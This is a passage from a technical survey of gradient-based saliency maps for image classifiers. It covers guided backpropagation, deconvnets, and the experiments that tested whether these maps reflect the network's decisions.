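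Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) offered a rival explanation in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They attributed the noise to irrelevant features that get through the ReLUs in the forward pass. To show that gradient maps can highlight useless pixels, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 after covering the top-left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random values. The network was about as accurate as without the patches, and its gradient maps were clearly non-zero on the patch.

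Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't justify their conclusion that saliency maps can be "untruthful". The patch is irrelevant to the task, but the network may still respond to it, and a non-zero derivative means that changing those pixels changes the score. In the version of the test that measured how much attribution fell on the patch, every image had the same patch, so training gave the network little reason to ignore changes in it. The result fits better with their own explanation, that ordinary training leaves irrelevant features in the network. They supported this with a second experiment on 100 images, where blocking activations on the object hurt the correct class much more than blocking activations on the background, although the filters seemed to respond about as readily to both.

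Their method, Rectified Gradient, blocks more of the signal. At each ReLU it multiplies the unit's activation *a* by the signal R and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

R · 1(a · R > τ)

In the three-unit network, the products of activation and signal are 6 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A threshold of zero passes only A, as guided backpropagation does. The two rules always agree at this threshold because activations are never negative, so the product is positive only when both the activation and the signal are positive. Kim and colleagues proved that Rectified Gradient with τ = 0 gives the guided map multiplied by the input image, with negative values in the result set to zero.

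They set τ separately for each layer, at a chosen percentile of the products. On photographs of butterflies, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most products are zero, and they looked like guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Above the 80th percentile the background began to disappear, and above the 95th mainly the spots on the wings remained. Because the user's choice of percentile determines how clean the picture is, a clean background is not evidence that the network ignored the background.

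The final multiplication by the image causes a separate problem because a pixel with the value 0 gets a value of 0 in the map, whatever its influence. Smilkov and colleagues had given the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map can never highlight if 0 stands for black. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) found this bias in Rectified Gradient's maps of owl photographs and proposed omitting the multiplication, which preserved the reduction in noise.

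### Newer evidence on the cause

Later work has mostly looked to the network's design for the cause of the speckle. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced much of the fine detail in gradients to max pooling, which sends the whole signal to one position in each region. Networks with average pooling, which spreads the signal evenly, had much less of this detail.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested how the ReLU's sharp bend at zero affects the speckle in gradient maps. They trained networks that differed only in the sharpness of this bend, using a smooth relative of the ReLU called softplus. To measure the speckle, they split each map into coarse and fine patterns and computed the average spatial frequency, which is higher for more speckled maps. On all four datasets, a sharper bend produced more speckle.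 They argue that the speckle reflects the network's real reliance on abrupt changes in its input, and that methods that smooth it away describe a substitute network. Their mathematical argument depends on approximations that may not hold for every architecture, but the experiment shows that changing the network alone can remove much of the speckle.

They also measured guided backpropagation, averaging over 1,000 images:

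| Network | Activation function | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | ReLU | 0.390 | 0.300 |
| Same design, smooth activation | Softplus | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 0.263 | 0.294 |
| ViT-B16 (a vision transformer) | GELU | 0.222 | 0.222 |

On the small ReLU network, guided backpropagation gave smoother maps. On ResNet-50, a much deeper and widely used network, its maps were slightly grainier than the gradient's. So the method doesn't reduce noise in every network, at least on this measure. Mehrpanah and colleagues also use the difference between the two columns to estimate how far a method departs from the true gradient. This is a weak test, since two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different pixels.

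A more recent remedy, proposed in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), softens the first condition at each ReLU instead of adding a second strict one, as guided backpropagation does. The reasoning resembles SmoothGrad's. If the input to a ReLU varies around X with a standard deviation of σ, the unit is active for a fraction Φ(X/σ) of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method replaces the yes-or-no mask with a fraction of this kind and keeps negative signals. In the three-unit network with σ = 1, the fractions are 0.999 for A, 0.023 for B and 0.841 for C, and the map is (2.84, 1.13). This is close to the gradient's (3, 1) and far from the guided map's (2, 2).

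On a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the soft mask made the maps much more stable. A score for how much the map changes after a slight change to the image fell from 0.95 to 0.12. On mosaics of several photographs, a score for how much of the map falls on the right class rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not include guided backpropagation in the comparison, but their results show that a method can remove much of the instability without discarding the negative signals.

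### Overriding the derivative in software

The identical figures for the softplus network and the vision transformer come from the way the software works.

Programs for training networks compute derivatives automatically, but let a programmer replace the derivative of a single function. Guided backpropagation only requires replacing the derivative of the ReLU. The forward pass stays the same, so the network's predictions don't change. SignXAI, an open-source library of explanation methods, does this with a substitute ReLU whose backward step multiplies the signal by 1 if both the signal and the ReLU's input are positive, and by 0 otherwise.

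Captum, a PyTorch library, leaves the ReLU in place and attaches a hook to it, a function that alters the backward signal. For guided backpropagation, the hook sets negative values to zero in the gradient that the ReLU normally computes. For the deconvnet, it discards that gradient and sets negative values to zero in the signal from the layer above. A single setting in the code switches between the two methods.

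The hooks attach only to layers declared as ReLU modules. PyTorch also allows a ReLU to be written as a plain function call, but according to Captum's documentation, its override doesn't work there. The code doesn't check for this, so if a model has no ReLU modules, it attaches no hooks and returns the ordinary gradient as the guided backpropagation result.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested pretrained networks with Captum. A softplus or GELU network has no ReLU modules for Captum to hook, so they very likely compared the gradient with itself. That would explain why the guided figures match the gradient's to the last digit. The zero difference in those two rows is therefore no evidence that guided backpropagation is faithful in modern networks.

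Even on a plain ReLU network, "guided backpropagation" can refer to more than one procedure. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested two versions of both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, one that changed every ReLU and one that changed only those in the convolutional layers. In a network with fully connected layers near the output, the second version lets negative signals pass back through those layers to the convolutions. A published result may depend on which version the researchers used.

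### Other activations, residual connections and transformers

A hook for GELU could implement guided backpropagation in more than one way. *DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers, writes GELU as x · Φ(x), the input times a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because the gate is smooth, no clear line separates active from inactive units, and the forward mask has no obvious equivalent. GELU also dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its derivative is negative on part of that range. At an input of −1 the derivative is about −0.08, so a backward signal of −1 becomes +0.08. This signal survives if the hook removes negative values after applying the derivative, as Captum's does for the ReLU, but not if it removes them before. The order makes no difference for the ReLU, so the original definition gives no guidance on which to use for GELU.

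Residual connections cause less trouble. They add a layer's input to its output, which lets information bypass the layer. Because addition is linear, the backward signal goes down both branches and adds up below them. As Satkiewicz and colleagues note, this needs no special rule. But the guided rule acts only where the signal meets a ReLU. In ResNet-50, a ReLU follows each addition, so the rule covers both branches. In a transformer, the residual path has no activation function, so negative signals can travel all the way down it.

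Transformers also contain operations that the ReLU rules were not designed for. An attention layer mixes information from different parts of the image in proportions that depend on the image, and a normalisation layer divides by a number computed from its own input. The true gradient includes the effect of each pixel on those proportions and divisors. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave out that effect by treating the proportions, divisors and gates as fixed at their values for the given image. Across several explanation procedures and measures, their replacement for the gradient did better in 33 of 40 comparisons on two convolutional networks. On a transformer, it did better in only 13 of 20 and worse in five.

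*HiLRP* (2026) likewise assigns a separate backward rule to each type of layer in a vision transformer: normalisation, GELU, attention, linear and convolutional. Before computing a map, it checks that every normalisation layer it needs to modify is running the modified version, and stops if one isn't.

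## What the authors learned by looking at the pictures

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) and Springenberg and colleagues (2014) judged their methods mostly by eye. Zeiler and Fergus used deconvnet pictures to describe what each layer of a classifier had learned and to redesign its first two layers. Springenberg and colleagues compared pictures from three backward passes to see which was clearest.

### Nine activations per feature map

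Zeiler and Fergus picked feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5 of their trained classifier. For each map, they found the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and projected each one back to pixels separately. They printed the projections beside the image patches they came from. The nine examples give some idea of how much a pattern can vary and still activate the same map.

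The pictures changed steadily from layer to layer:

- Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to text.
- Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes. One map responded to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs.
- Layer 5 responded to whole objects in different poses, including keyboards and dogs.

The patches varied more than the projections did. For one map in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all highlighted the grass in the background and left out the objects in front of it. This is the paper's best argument for using a deconvnet, since the patches alone would not have shown what the map responded to. It is plausible that the map responds to grass, but nobody tested this by covering the grass in those nine photographs and measuring the activation again.

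Some of the progression also appears in measurements made without the pictures. In the same study, a new classifier trained on layer 1's features alone recognised 24.6% of the photographs in Caltech-256, a collection with 256 classes. Accuracy rose with each deeper layer tested, reaching 51.3% with layer 4, 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. In their 2013 preprint, Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs and found that small changes altered the first layer's features drastically and the top layer's much less.

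The researchers also tested object parts by masking the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in photographs of five dogs and checking whether the layer-5 features rose and fell in the same way for every dog. The average disagreement was between 0.067 and 0.079 for eyes and noses, and 0.107 for masks in random places. So layer 5 treated corresponding parts somewhat alike, at least in five dogs facing the camera. By layer 7, the difference between face-part masks and random masks had nearly disappeared.

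The claim about whole objects in layer 5 is less certain. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and concluded that the networks rely mostly on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was smoothed away. It kept 83% when each photograph was cut into a 3×3 grid and the pieces were shuffled. With a 6×6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

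The ResNet-50 therefore relied heavily on the shapes of parts and rather little on how they fitted together. If the same was true of the 2013 classifier, a projection that looks like a whole dog may come from a unit that would respond about as strongly to a dog in pieces. Better training reduces this dependence. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6×6 grid.

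### What the strongest activations leave out

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed that the strongest activations alone can be badly misleading. They recorded the activations of AlexNet (Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012) for 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly.

For one unit in the first fully connected layer, 59 of the 60 strongest activations came from photographs of monarch butterflies, but these were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. A figure showing the top nine photographs would contain at least eight monarchs, and anyone who saw it would mistake the unit for a monarch detector. Even at the lower threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else, partly because monarchs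 are so rare in the collection. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

Images that activate a unit also can't show on their own whether a description of it is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds to pets, so only the dogs and the cat activate it. Someone who looks only at those three photographs can't tell whether the unit responds to pets or to animals in general. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo rule out "animal" because they leave the unit inactive. The figures in the 2013 study contain no weak or inactive examples, so the description "dog faces" in layer 4 could be too broad in the same way.

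*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one description of one unit against a whole image collection costs about $600 if three people rate every image. By choosing more carefully which images to show and how to combine the ratings, the researchers cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720.

Another approach is to test whether a unit's top images help predict which new images will activate it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a language model, GPT-5.4, a unit's 20 strongest images with maps of where the unit was active, then has it pick out the five activating images from ten it hasn't seen. This would expose a wrong description, but it is less good at catching one that is too broad. The other five images are drawn at random from the half of the collection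 that activates the unit least, so "animal" would probably do nearly as well as "pet".

### How early the layers form

Zeiler and Fergus also followed feature maps through training, which ran for 70 epochs, or passes through the training photographs. At eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64, they projected the strongest activation that a map produced anywhere in the training set. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones took 40 to 50 epochs to develop. They concluded that networks should train until they have fully converged.

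The change can't be dated that precisely from the published pictures, since there are none between epochs 40 and 64. The pictures are also hard to compare, because each one comes from whichever training photograph activates the map most strongly at that point in training. When a different photograph becomes the strongest, the picture changes suddenly, even if the filter has hardly changed. The researchers noted these jumps.

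Later measurements support the general order in which the layers of convolutional networks settle. *SVCCA* (2017) compared layers' activations numerically during training on CIFAR-10 and found that layers near the input settled first, except for the very top layers. Freezing the lower layers early and training only the ones above saved computation and improved accuracy. Vision transformers may behave differently. According to *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), the last layer's features were stable by epoch 300, while the first layer's were less stable.

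### Repairing Krizhevsky's first two layers

The best-known result of the 2013 study is an improvement to AlexNet, whose first layer had 11×11 filters with a stride of 4. First-layer filters work directly on pixels, so anyone can view them as small colour images without a deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus saw filters for very fine and very broad patterns, with little in between.

Inspecting the second layer did require the deconvnet. Its pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. For example, if stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a filter that moves 4 pixels at a time lands one pixel short of a full repeat at each step. Its responses therefore change slowly and repeat only every 20 pixels, which looks like broad stripes to the next layer. With a stride of 2, the filter takes two and a half samples per repeat, just enough to follow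 the real stripes.

To fix this, the researchers shrank the filters to 7×7 and halved the stride to 2. The new first-layer filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing disappeared from the second layer's pictures. The researchers also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, so they scaled down any filter whose weights grew past a fixed size.

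Then they compared error rates on the validation photographs. A photograph counts as a top-5 error only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.

| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's design, retrained | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned, with half as many units in each fully connected hidden layer | 40.2% | 17.6% |
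| Redesigned, with more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The fall from 18.1% to 16.5% is a substantial gain, equal to 800 photographs. It is unclear how much of it came from the repair, because the two networks differed in other ways. The redesigned network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where Krizhevsky and colleagues had left some out to split their network across two graphics processors. The published tables include no run that changes only the first layer. Halving the first layer's stride also gives that layer about four times as many positions, so it passes on more information whether or not aliasing was a problem.

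Even if the changes to the first layer account for all of the improvement, the lower error rate is very little evidence that the pictures are accurate, because the same redesign would have lowered the error just as much if someone had guessed it. There is some evidence for the pictures, since they led to a specific diagnosis and the artefacts went away when the stride got smaller, as they should have if the defect was real. But this is a single success, and there is no record of how often diagnoses from such pictures led to no improvement.

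Later work supports the diagnosis of aliasing. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) found that aliasing harms ResNets, mostly in shortcut connections that skip positions right after a 1×1 convolution. Adding smoothing filters in selected places gave 77.47% accuracy, but adding them to every convolutional layer cut accuracy to 61.00%. Adding one to the first layer also did harm, since a 7×7 filter can learn to smooth. An 11×11 filter can too, but at a stride of 4 it would have to remove everything that repeats more often than every 8 pixels, including a lot of useful detail.

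Springenberg and colleagues did not apply this lesson in their 2014 ImageNet network. Its first layer used 11×11 filters with a stride of 4, though they expected a larger network with 3×3 filters and a stride of 1 to do better.

### Covering parts of the photograph

The 2013 study contains one direct check on the projections. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three photographs. At each position they recorded the network's most likely class, the probability of the correct class, and the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Activity in the map fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the map's projection. They took this as validation of their other pictures as well.

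The same experiment showed what the classification depended on, and this often differed from what had excited the strongest map:

| Correct class | What excited the strongest map | What the classifier was most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog |

In the first photograph, the strongest feature map and the classifier both depended on the Pomeranian's face. When the face was covered but a ball was still visible, the network's best guess became "tennis ball". In the other two photographs, the projection of the strongest map would have suggested the wrong reason for the network's answer. Layer 5 has 256 feature maps and the classifier uses many of them together, so the most active one does not necessarily support the winning class.

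The grey square is a sound but weak test of the projections. It supports the claim that they mark roughly the right place, but it can't show whether the fine lines inside that place are right, because a square large enough to hide a dog's face hides all of them at once. A featureless blob drawn over the map's most active position would probably have passed too. The test also covered only three photographs. The researchers had both the projections and the measured drops in activity, but they published no score for how well the two agreed, and they didn't run the gradient map through the same test for comparison.

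Covering part of an image can also change a network's prediction for reasons unrelated to what was covered. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out 75 small patches per ImageNet photograph shifted a ResNet-50's predictions towards unrelated classes such as crossword and jigsaw puzzle. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions of medical images pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

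This is less of a worry for the 2013 test, which compared the effects of a single square in different positions. The square was about equally strange wherever it was placed, and in most places the network still recognised the Pomeranian. The drop when the square covered the face must therefore be partly due to hiding the face itself.

### Three backward passes side by side

Springenberg and colleagues compared the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation on their network without pooling. After training, they replaced the strides with 2×2 max pooling to provide the switches the deconvnet needs. For each of four photographs, they produced pictures starting from the largest activation in the last convolutional layer and from the largest in the layer just before the softmax.

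Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures, and the deconvnet did poorly even with switches. The authors found the difference in quality striking. For two layers in the middle of the network, they published only pictures made with guided backpropagation, using the ten image patches that activated each filter most strongly.

Adding max pooling to a network after training changes the values that its later layers receive. A convolution with a stride of 2 computes one response where a stride of 1 would compute four. With pooling added, the network computes all four and keeps the largest. If the four are 0, 3, 1 and 2, and the original network computed only the first, the next layer now receives 3 instead of 0, but its weights were trained on the old values. The switches therefore come from a network that was never trained with pooling, and the deconvnet relies on them more than guided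 backpropagation does.

Springenberg and colleagues recognised that this might explain the deconvnet's poor results, so they ran a control on CaffeNet, a public network closely based on AlexNet. CaffeNet had max pooling from the start. They began from the largest logit for each of four photographs, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet. This answers the objection about pooling reasonably well, though four photographs are few and they did not score the comparison.

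It is unclear how much a clean picture shows about the network. Zeiler and Fergus had also judged by appearance when they rejected the forward mask, so in both studies the look of the results helped decide the backward rule. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) lists this as a major limitation of visualisation in general, because the interpretation is subjective and usually comes from the people who invented the method. Nobody can tell from the picture alone whether a crisp outline of a cat appears because the unit depends on that outline or because the backward pass tends to redraw strong edges whatever the unit depends on.

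Starting from the most active unit made the problem worse. In a photograph of a cat, that unit is quite likely to have something to do with cats, so a picture of the cat looks like a success whether or not it depends on the unit. A more demanding test would keep the photograph and start from a different unit. Researchers who later tried this found that the picture barely changed.

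## Experiments that swap the backward rule or the chosen unit

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi compared different units on the same photograph. They also changed the rules of the backward pass one at a time to find out which rule produces the edges, which produces the sharpness and which produces the outline of the object.

### What a reversed layer receives

In their framework, a forward layer turns its input x into an output y and saves some extra information r. The reversed layer takes the backward signal ŷ from the layer above, together with r, and produces a signal x̂ for the layer below:

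- forward: x → (y, r)
- reversed: (ŷ, r) → x̂

Mahendran and Vedaldi call r "bottleneck information" because it is usually much smaller than x. In these networks, r consists of the switches and the forward masks.

For a given network and set of rules, the picture depends only on the starting signal, which selects the unit, and the information saved from the photograph. An experimenter can change either one while keeping the other fixed.

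### Eight backward passes

The experiment combined two ways to unpool with four ways to reverse a ReLU, giving eight backward passes. Unpooling sent the signal either to the position recorded by the switch or always to the centre of the pooling region. At each ReLU, the backward pass applied the forward mask, the backward ReLU, both, or neither. With switches, the mask alone gives the ordinary gradient, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call SaliNet, and the backward ReLU alone gives the deconvnet. Using both gives DeSaliNet, which follows the same rule as guided backpropagation.

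They ran all eight on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. They call the network AlexNet in the text but VGG-16, a deeper network with 16 layers of weights, in the figure's caption. The image's edges appeared only in passes with the backward ReLU. The forward mask made the pictures much sharper, while the switches made them only slightly clearer. With both ReLU rules and no switches, the picture was arguably crisper than the deconvnet's.

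The backward ReLU can recover edges only with a record of where they were, which either masks or switches can supply.

The small effect of the switches agrees with the 2014 report by Springenberg and colleagues that guided backpropagation worked equally well without them. The deconvnet relies more on the switches because it does not use the ReLU masks from the forward pass. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that the deconvnet's picture from a small network with random weights was noise until they added max pooling.

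The ranking of the three ingredients comes from looking at pictures of one trilobite, although the paper's supplement has more examples. Mahendran and Vedaldi got blurrier deconvnet pictures than Zeiler and Fergus had published. They suspected the difference came from the customised AlexNet used in the 2013 study, but couldn't obtain a copy to check.

### A different unit, nearly the same picture

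In the other experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the resulting masks and switches, and changed only the starting signal. They started from the most active unit, a random unit, and a mixture that gave every unit a random non-negative weight. The three pictures barely differed, especially in the deeper layers, whether they used the deconvnet, the gradient or DeSaliNet.

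This is a serious problem for anyone who reads such a picture as showing what one unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus used the photographs that activated a unit most strongly, and a viewer can learn a lot about the unit from those photographs alone, before the backward pass begins. If a unit responds to dogs' faces, its top photographs will contain dogs' faces, and a backward pass that redraws the main object in any photograph will draw a dog's face.

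For example, Zeiler and Fergus found a layer-5 feature map that seemed to respond to grass. To show that the grass was specific to that map, they would have needed to project other layer-5 maps from the same nine photographs and get a different result. They did not publish such a control.

The location of a picture can also mislead. The network's architecture determines which pixels can reach a unit, and the signal fades towards the edges of that area. A picture from the last pooling layer can therefore cover only part of the photograph without the unit having picked out that part. When Mahendran and Vedaldi rescaled a picture to bring out its faint values, it spread over a much larger area. This weakens the grey-square test from 2013, because covering the middle of the area that feeds a unit is likely to reduce its activity whatever the projection shows there.

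Gradient and DeSaliNet pictures still emphasised whatever foreground object the network had recognised, such as people's faces, regardless of the starting unit. Deconvnet pictures that started from the logits were almost uniform across the photograph, because the deconvnet lacks the forward mask that the other two methods use.

This also explains how Simonyan and colleagues (2013) could locate objects with the gradient of a class logit. The map shows where the object is, but most of that information comes from the masks and switches rather than from the chosen class.

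Synthesising an image by maximising a unit's activation avoids the problem. The process starts from a blank or random image, so the masks and switches don't come from a chosen photograph, and they change as the image changes.

### How much of the photograph the masks and switches hold

To measure how much the saved information reveals about a photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained further networks to reconstruct the photograph from the classifier's output. Some of these networks also received the masks, some the switches, and some both. If the squared-error measure of the reconstruction is set at 100 for masks alone, the reported differences work out as follows:

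| Extra information | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Masks | 100 |
| Switches | 64 |
| Masks and switches | 54 |

So the switches hold more usable information about the photograph than the masks do, even though they made less difference to the trilobite pictures. These results are compatible because a trained reconstruction network can learn to combine the switches in any useful way, while the backward pass only uses them to decide where to put each value. The amount of information available to a backward pass is therefore a poor guide to what its picture will show.

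### The comparison with Fourier phase

Masks and switches record where units were active but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this information to the phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase sets the position of its peaks. Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers but keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognisable, and the result looks rather like a deconvnet or DeSaliNet picture.

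Changing the phase of a wave by Δθ shifts the wave by −Δθ/ω, where ω is its frequency. For a wave that repeats every 8 pixels, ω is π/4, so a phase change of π/2 moves it by 2 pixels. A change of π moves it by 4 pixels, which swaps light and dark.

In the analogy, the switches preserve position and the backward ReLU preserves polarity, meaning which side of an edge is light. The filter (1, −1) responds when the left pixel is brighter than the right one. A backward signal of 3 produces the pattern (3, −3), which has the same polarity as the edge that excited the filter. A signal of −3 produces (−3, 3), which has the opposite polarity. The gradient contains both kinds of pattern, and they can cancel where they overlap. The backward ReLU removes the negative signals, so every remaining pattern has the polarity that excited its filter.

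This analogy plausibly explains the sharp edges, but it is not a derivation. It also suggests that an edge can look sharp because the stamps agree, even if the edge mattered little to the chosen unit. Later researchers proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image in certain random networks.

### Outlining objects

The highlighted foreground was useful for segmentation, or separating an object from its background. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the object's pixels. They ran a backward pass from the most active class unit and gave the resulting map to GrabCut, a program that uses colour to turn a rough indication of an object into an outline.

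They scored each outline by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true objects divided by the total area the two cover together. They also measured the percentage of pixels labelled correctly. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurry blob for every photograph.

| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet: overlap | AlexNet: correct pixels | VGG-16: overlap | VGG-16: correct pixels |
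|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 82.82 | 56.33 | 82.45 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57 | 82.31 | 56.25 | 83.29 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 75.85 | 48.16 | 76.52 |
| Fixed blob | 46.27 | 78.97 | 46.27 | 78.97 |

The gradient and DeSaliNet beat the blob by about ten points of overlap. The gradient almost matched a 2014 method by Guillaumin and colleagues, which scored 57.3 and was trained on data that included 60,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects. The deconvnet was only two points better than the blob on overlap and was worse on correct pixels.

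The photographs came from 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. For the other 230, the most active class unit couldn't represent the exact category in the photograph. Successful outlines in these photographs would fit the idea that the maps mark objects in general, but the published scores combine both groups.

DeSaliNet's sharper pictures gave no advantage over the gradient. This may be partly because of GrabCut, which seemed to work better with diffuse maps. A sharp map concentrates on the object's boundary and can leave holes in the middle. GrabCut also greatly improved the plain blob. The scores therefore measure how well a map works with GrabCut, and the gradient and DeSaliNet might rank differently with another program. The deconvnet's poor result is harder to explain this way, because its maps from the logits had so little selectivity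 for the foreground.

### Larger tests of the swap

Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the unit swap for the house photograph, referred readers to a supplement for more examples, and published no score for the pictures' similarity. Later researchers repeated the swap on many more images, mostly by changing the class logit.

In 2018 Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, picked two random VGG-16 class logits for each, and measured the distance between the two resulting maps. The distance was small for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, but much larger for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

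This confirms the 2016 result for two of the three methods and contradicts it for the gradient. The larger sample deserves more weight, but the two studies may have defined a change differently. Two speckled maps can differ at nearly every pixel and still cover the same animal. A large distance between maps also doesn't prove that they mark the right pixels for each class, because two maps of random noise would be far apart too.

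Vedaldi returned to the question in *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which compared VGG-16's maps for the most likely and least likely classes on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class. For one photograph of a fence and a corgi, the least likely class was "black widow spider". A map for the spider should have had little in common with a map for the corgi.

For guided backpropagation, the rank correlation between the maps for the two classes was close to 1 at every layer tested. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from least to most highlighted, so this order was nearly the same for both classes. Gradient maps that kept the signs of the derivatives and added them up across channels had a negative correlation, meaning that pixels that counted for one class tended to count against the other.

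The result extends beyond VGG-16. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, used 200 photographs and included ResNet-50 in their experiments. They compared maps for the correct class and a random class using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Most methods that modify the backward pass scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

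These tests swapped classes, but *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) came closer to the 2016 swap of units inside the network. The researchers started guided backpropagation in VGG-16 from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its non-zero ones. In the lower layers, the two maps differed in how closely they resembled the input image. In the higher layers, this difference fell to zero. However, the researchers compared the maps with the input image rather than with each other, so the higher-layer maps may still have differed.

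### Why the unit matters so little

Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed that the masks and switches largely determine the picture. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied this explanation to layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a class score among the pixels. The method's maps for different classes were almost identical in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Gu and colleagues argued that this happens because the masks and switches, which are the same for every class, determine which pixels can receive any of the signal.

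The masks and switches can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient uses the same ones as guided backpropagation, yet its maps change much more. Sixt and colleagues reject them as the cause and stress the loss of negative signals instead. The three-unit network from the section on guided backpropagation shows how this loss can hide a difference between classes.

In that network, only the hidden units A and C are active. A's weights on the two pixels are (1, 1) and C's are (−1, 1). The first score gives A a weight of 2 and C a weight of −1. Suppose a second score gives them weights of 1 and −3.

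| Method | Map for the first score | Map for the second score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

Brightening the second pixel raises the first score and lowers the second, as the gradient shows. Guided backpropagation removes C's negative signal in both cases and leaves only A's, so its two maps differ only in brightness. Software usually rescales each map for display, which would make the two pictures identical. The masks are the same throughout, so it is the backward ReLU that removes the difference. If the second score gave C a positive weight instead, C's signal would pass and the guided maps would differ in more than brightness.

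Rescaling may also hide some real information about the class. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) made a guided map for each class in photographs containing objects from several classes. The maps for any two classes in a photograph had almost exactly the same non-zero pixels, but before rescaling, their average values differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average. In the toy network, the difference is 50%.

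A difference in average brightness does not show which pixels belong to which class. To identify those pixels, Gu and Tresp rescaled two maps to the same total in each colour channel, subtracted one from the other and kept the positive values. They tried this on photographs that could be altered slightly to make VGG-16 misclassify them. Disturbing the pixels ranked highest by the subtracted map restored more of the network's accuracy than disturbing those ranked highest by the other methods they tested. The subtraction would leave nothing in the toy network, but in VGG-16 the guided maps evidently differ slightly in pattern as well as brightness, too little to notice when looking at either map alone.

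## Mathematical accounts of why the pictures resemble the input

If guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map of a photograph whichever class the backward pass starts from, the map may be little more than a reconstruction of the photograph. In 2018, Nie and colleagues proved that, in an untrained network with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for every class.

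### One layer of random filters

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer with N filters, followed by a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. It has no biases, and every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

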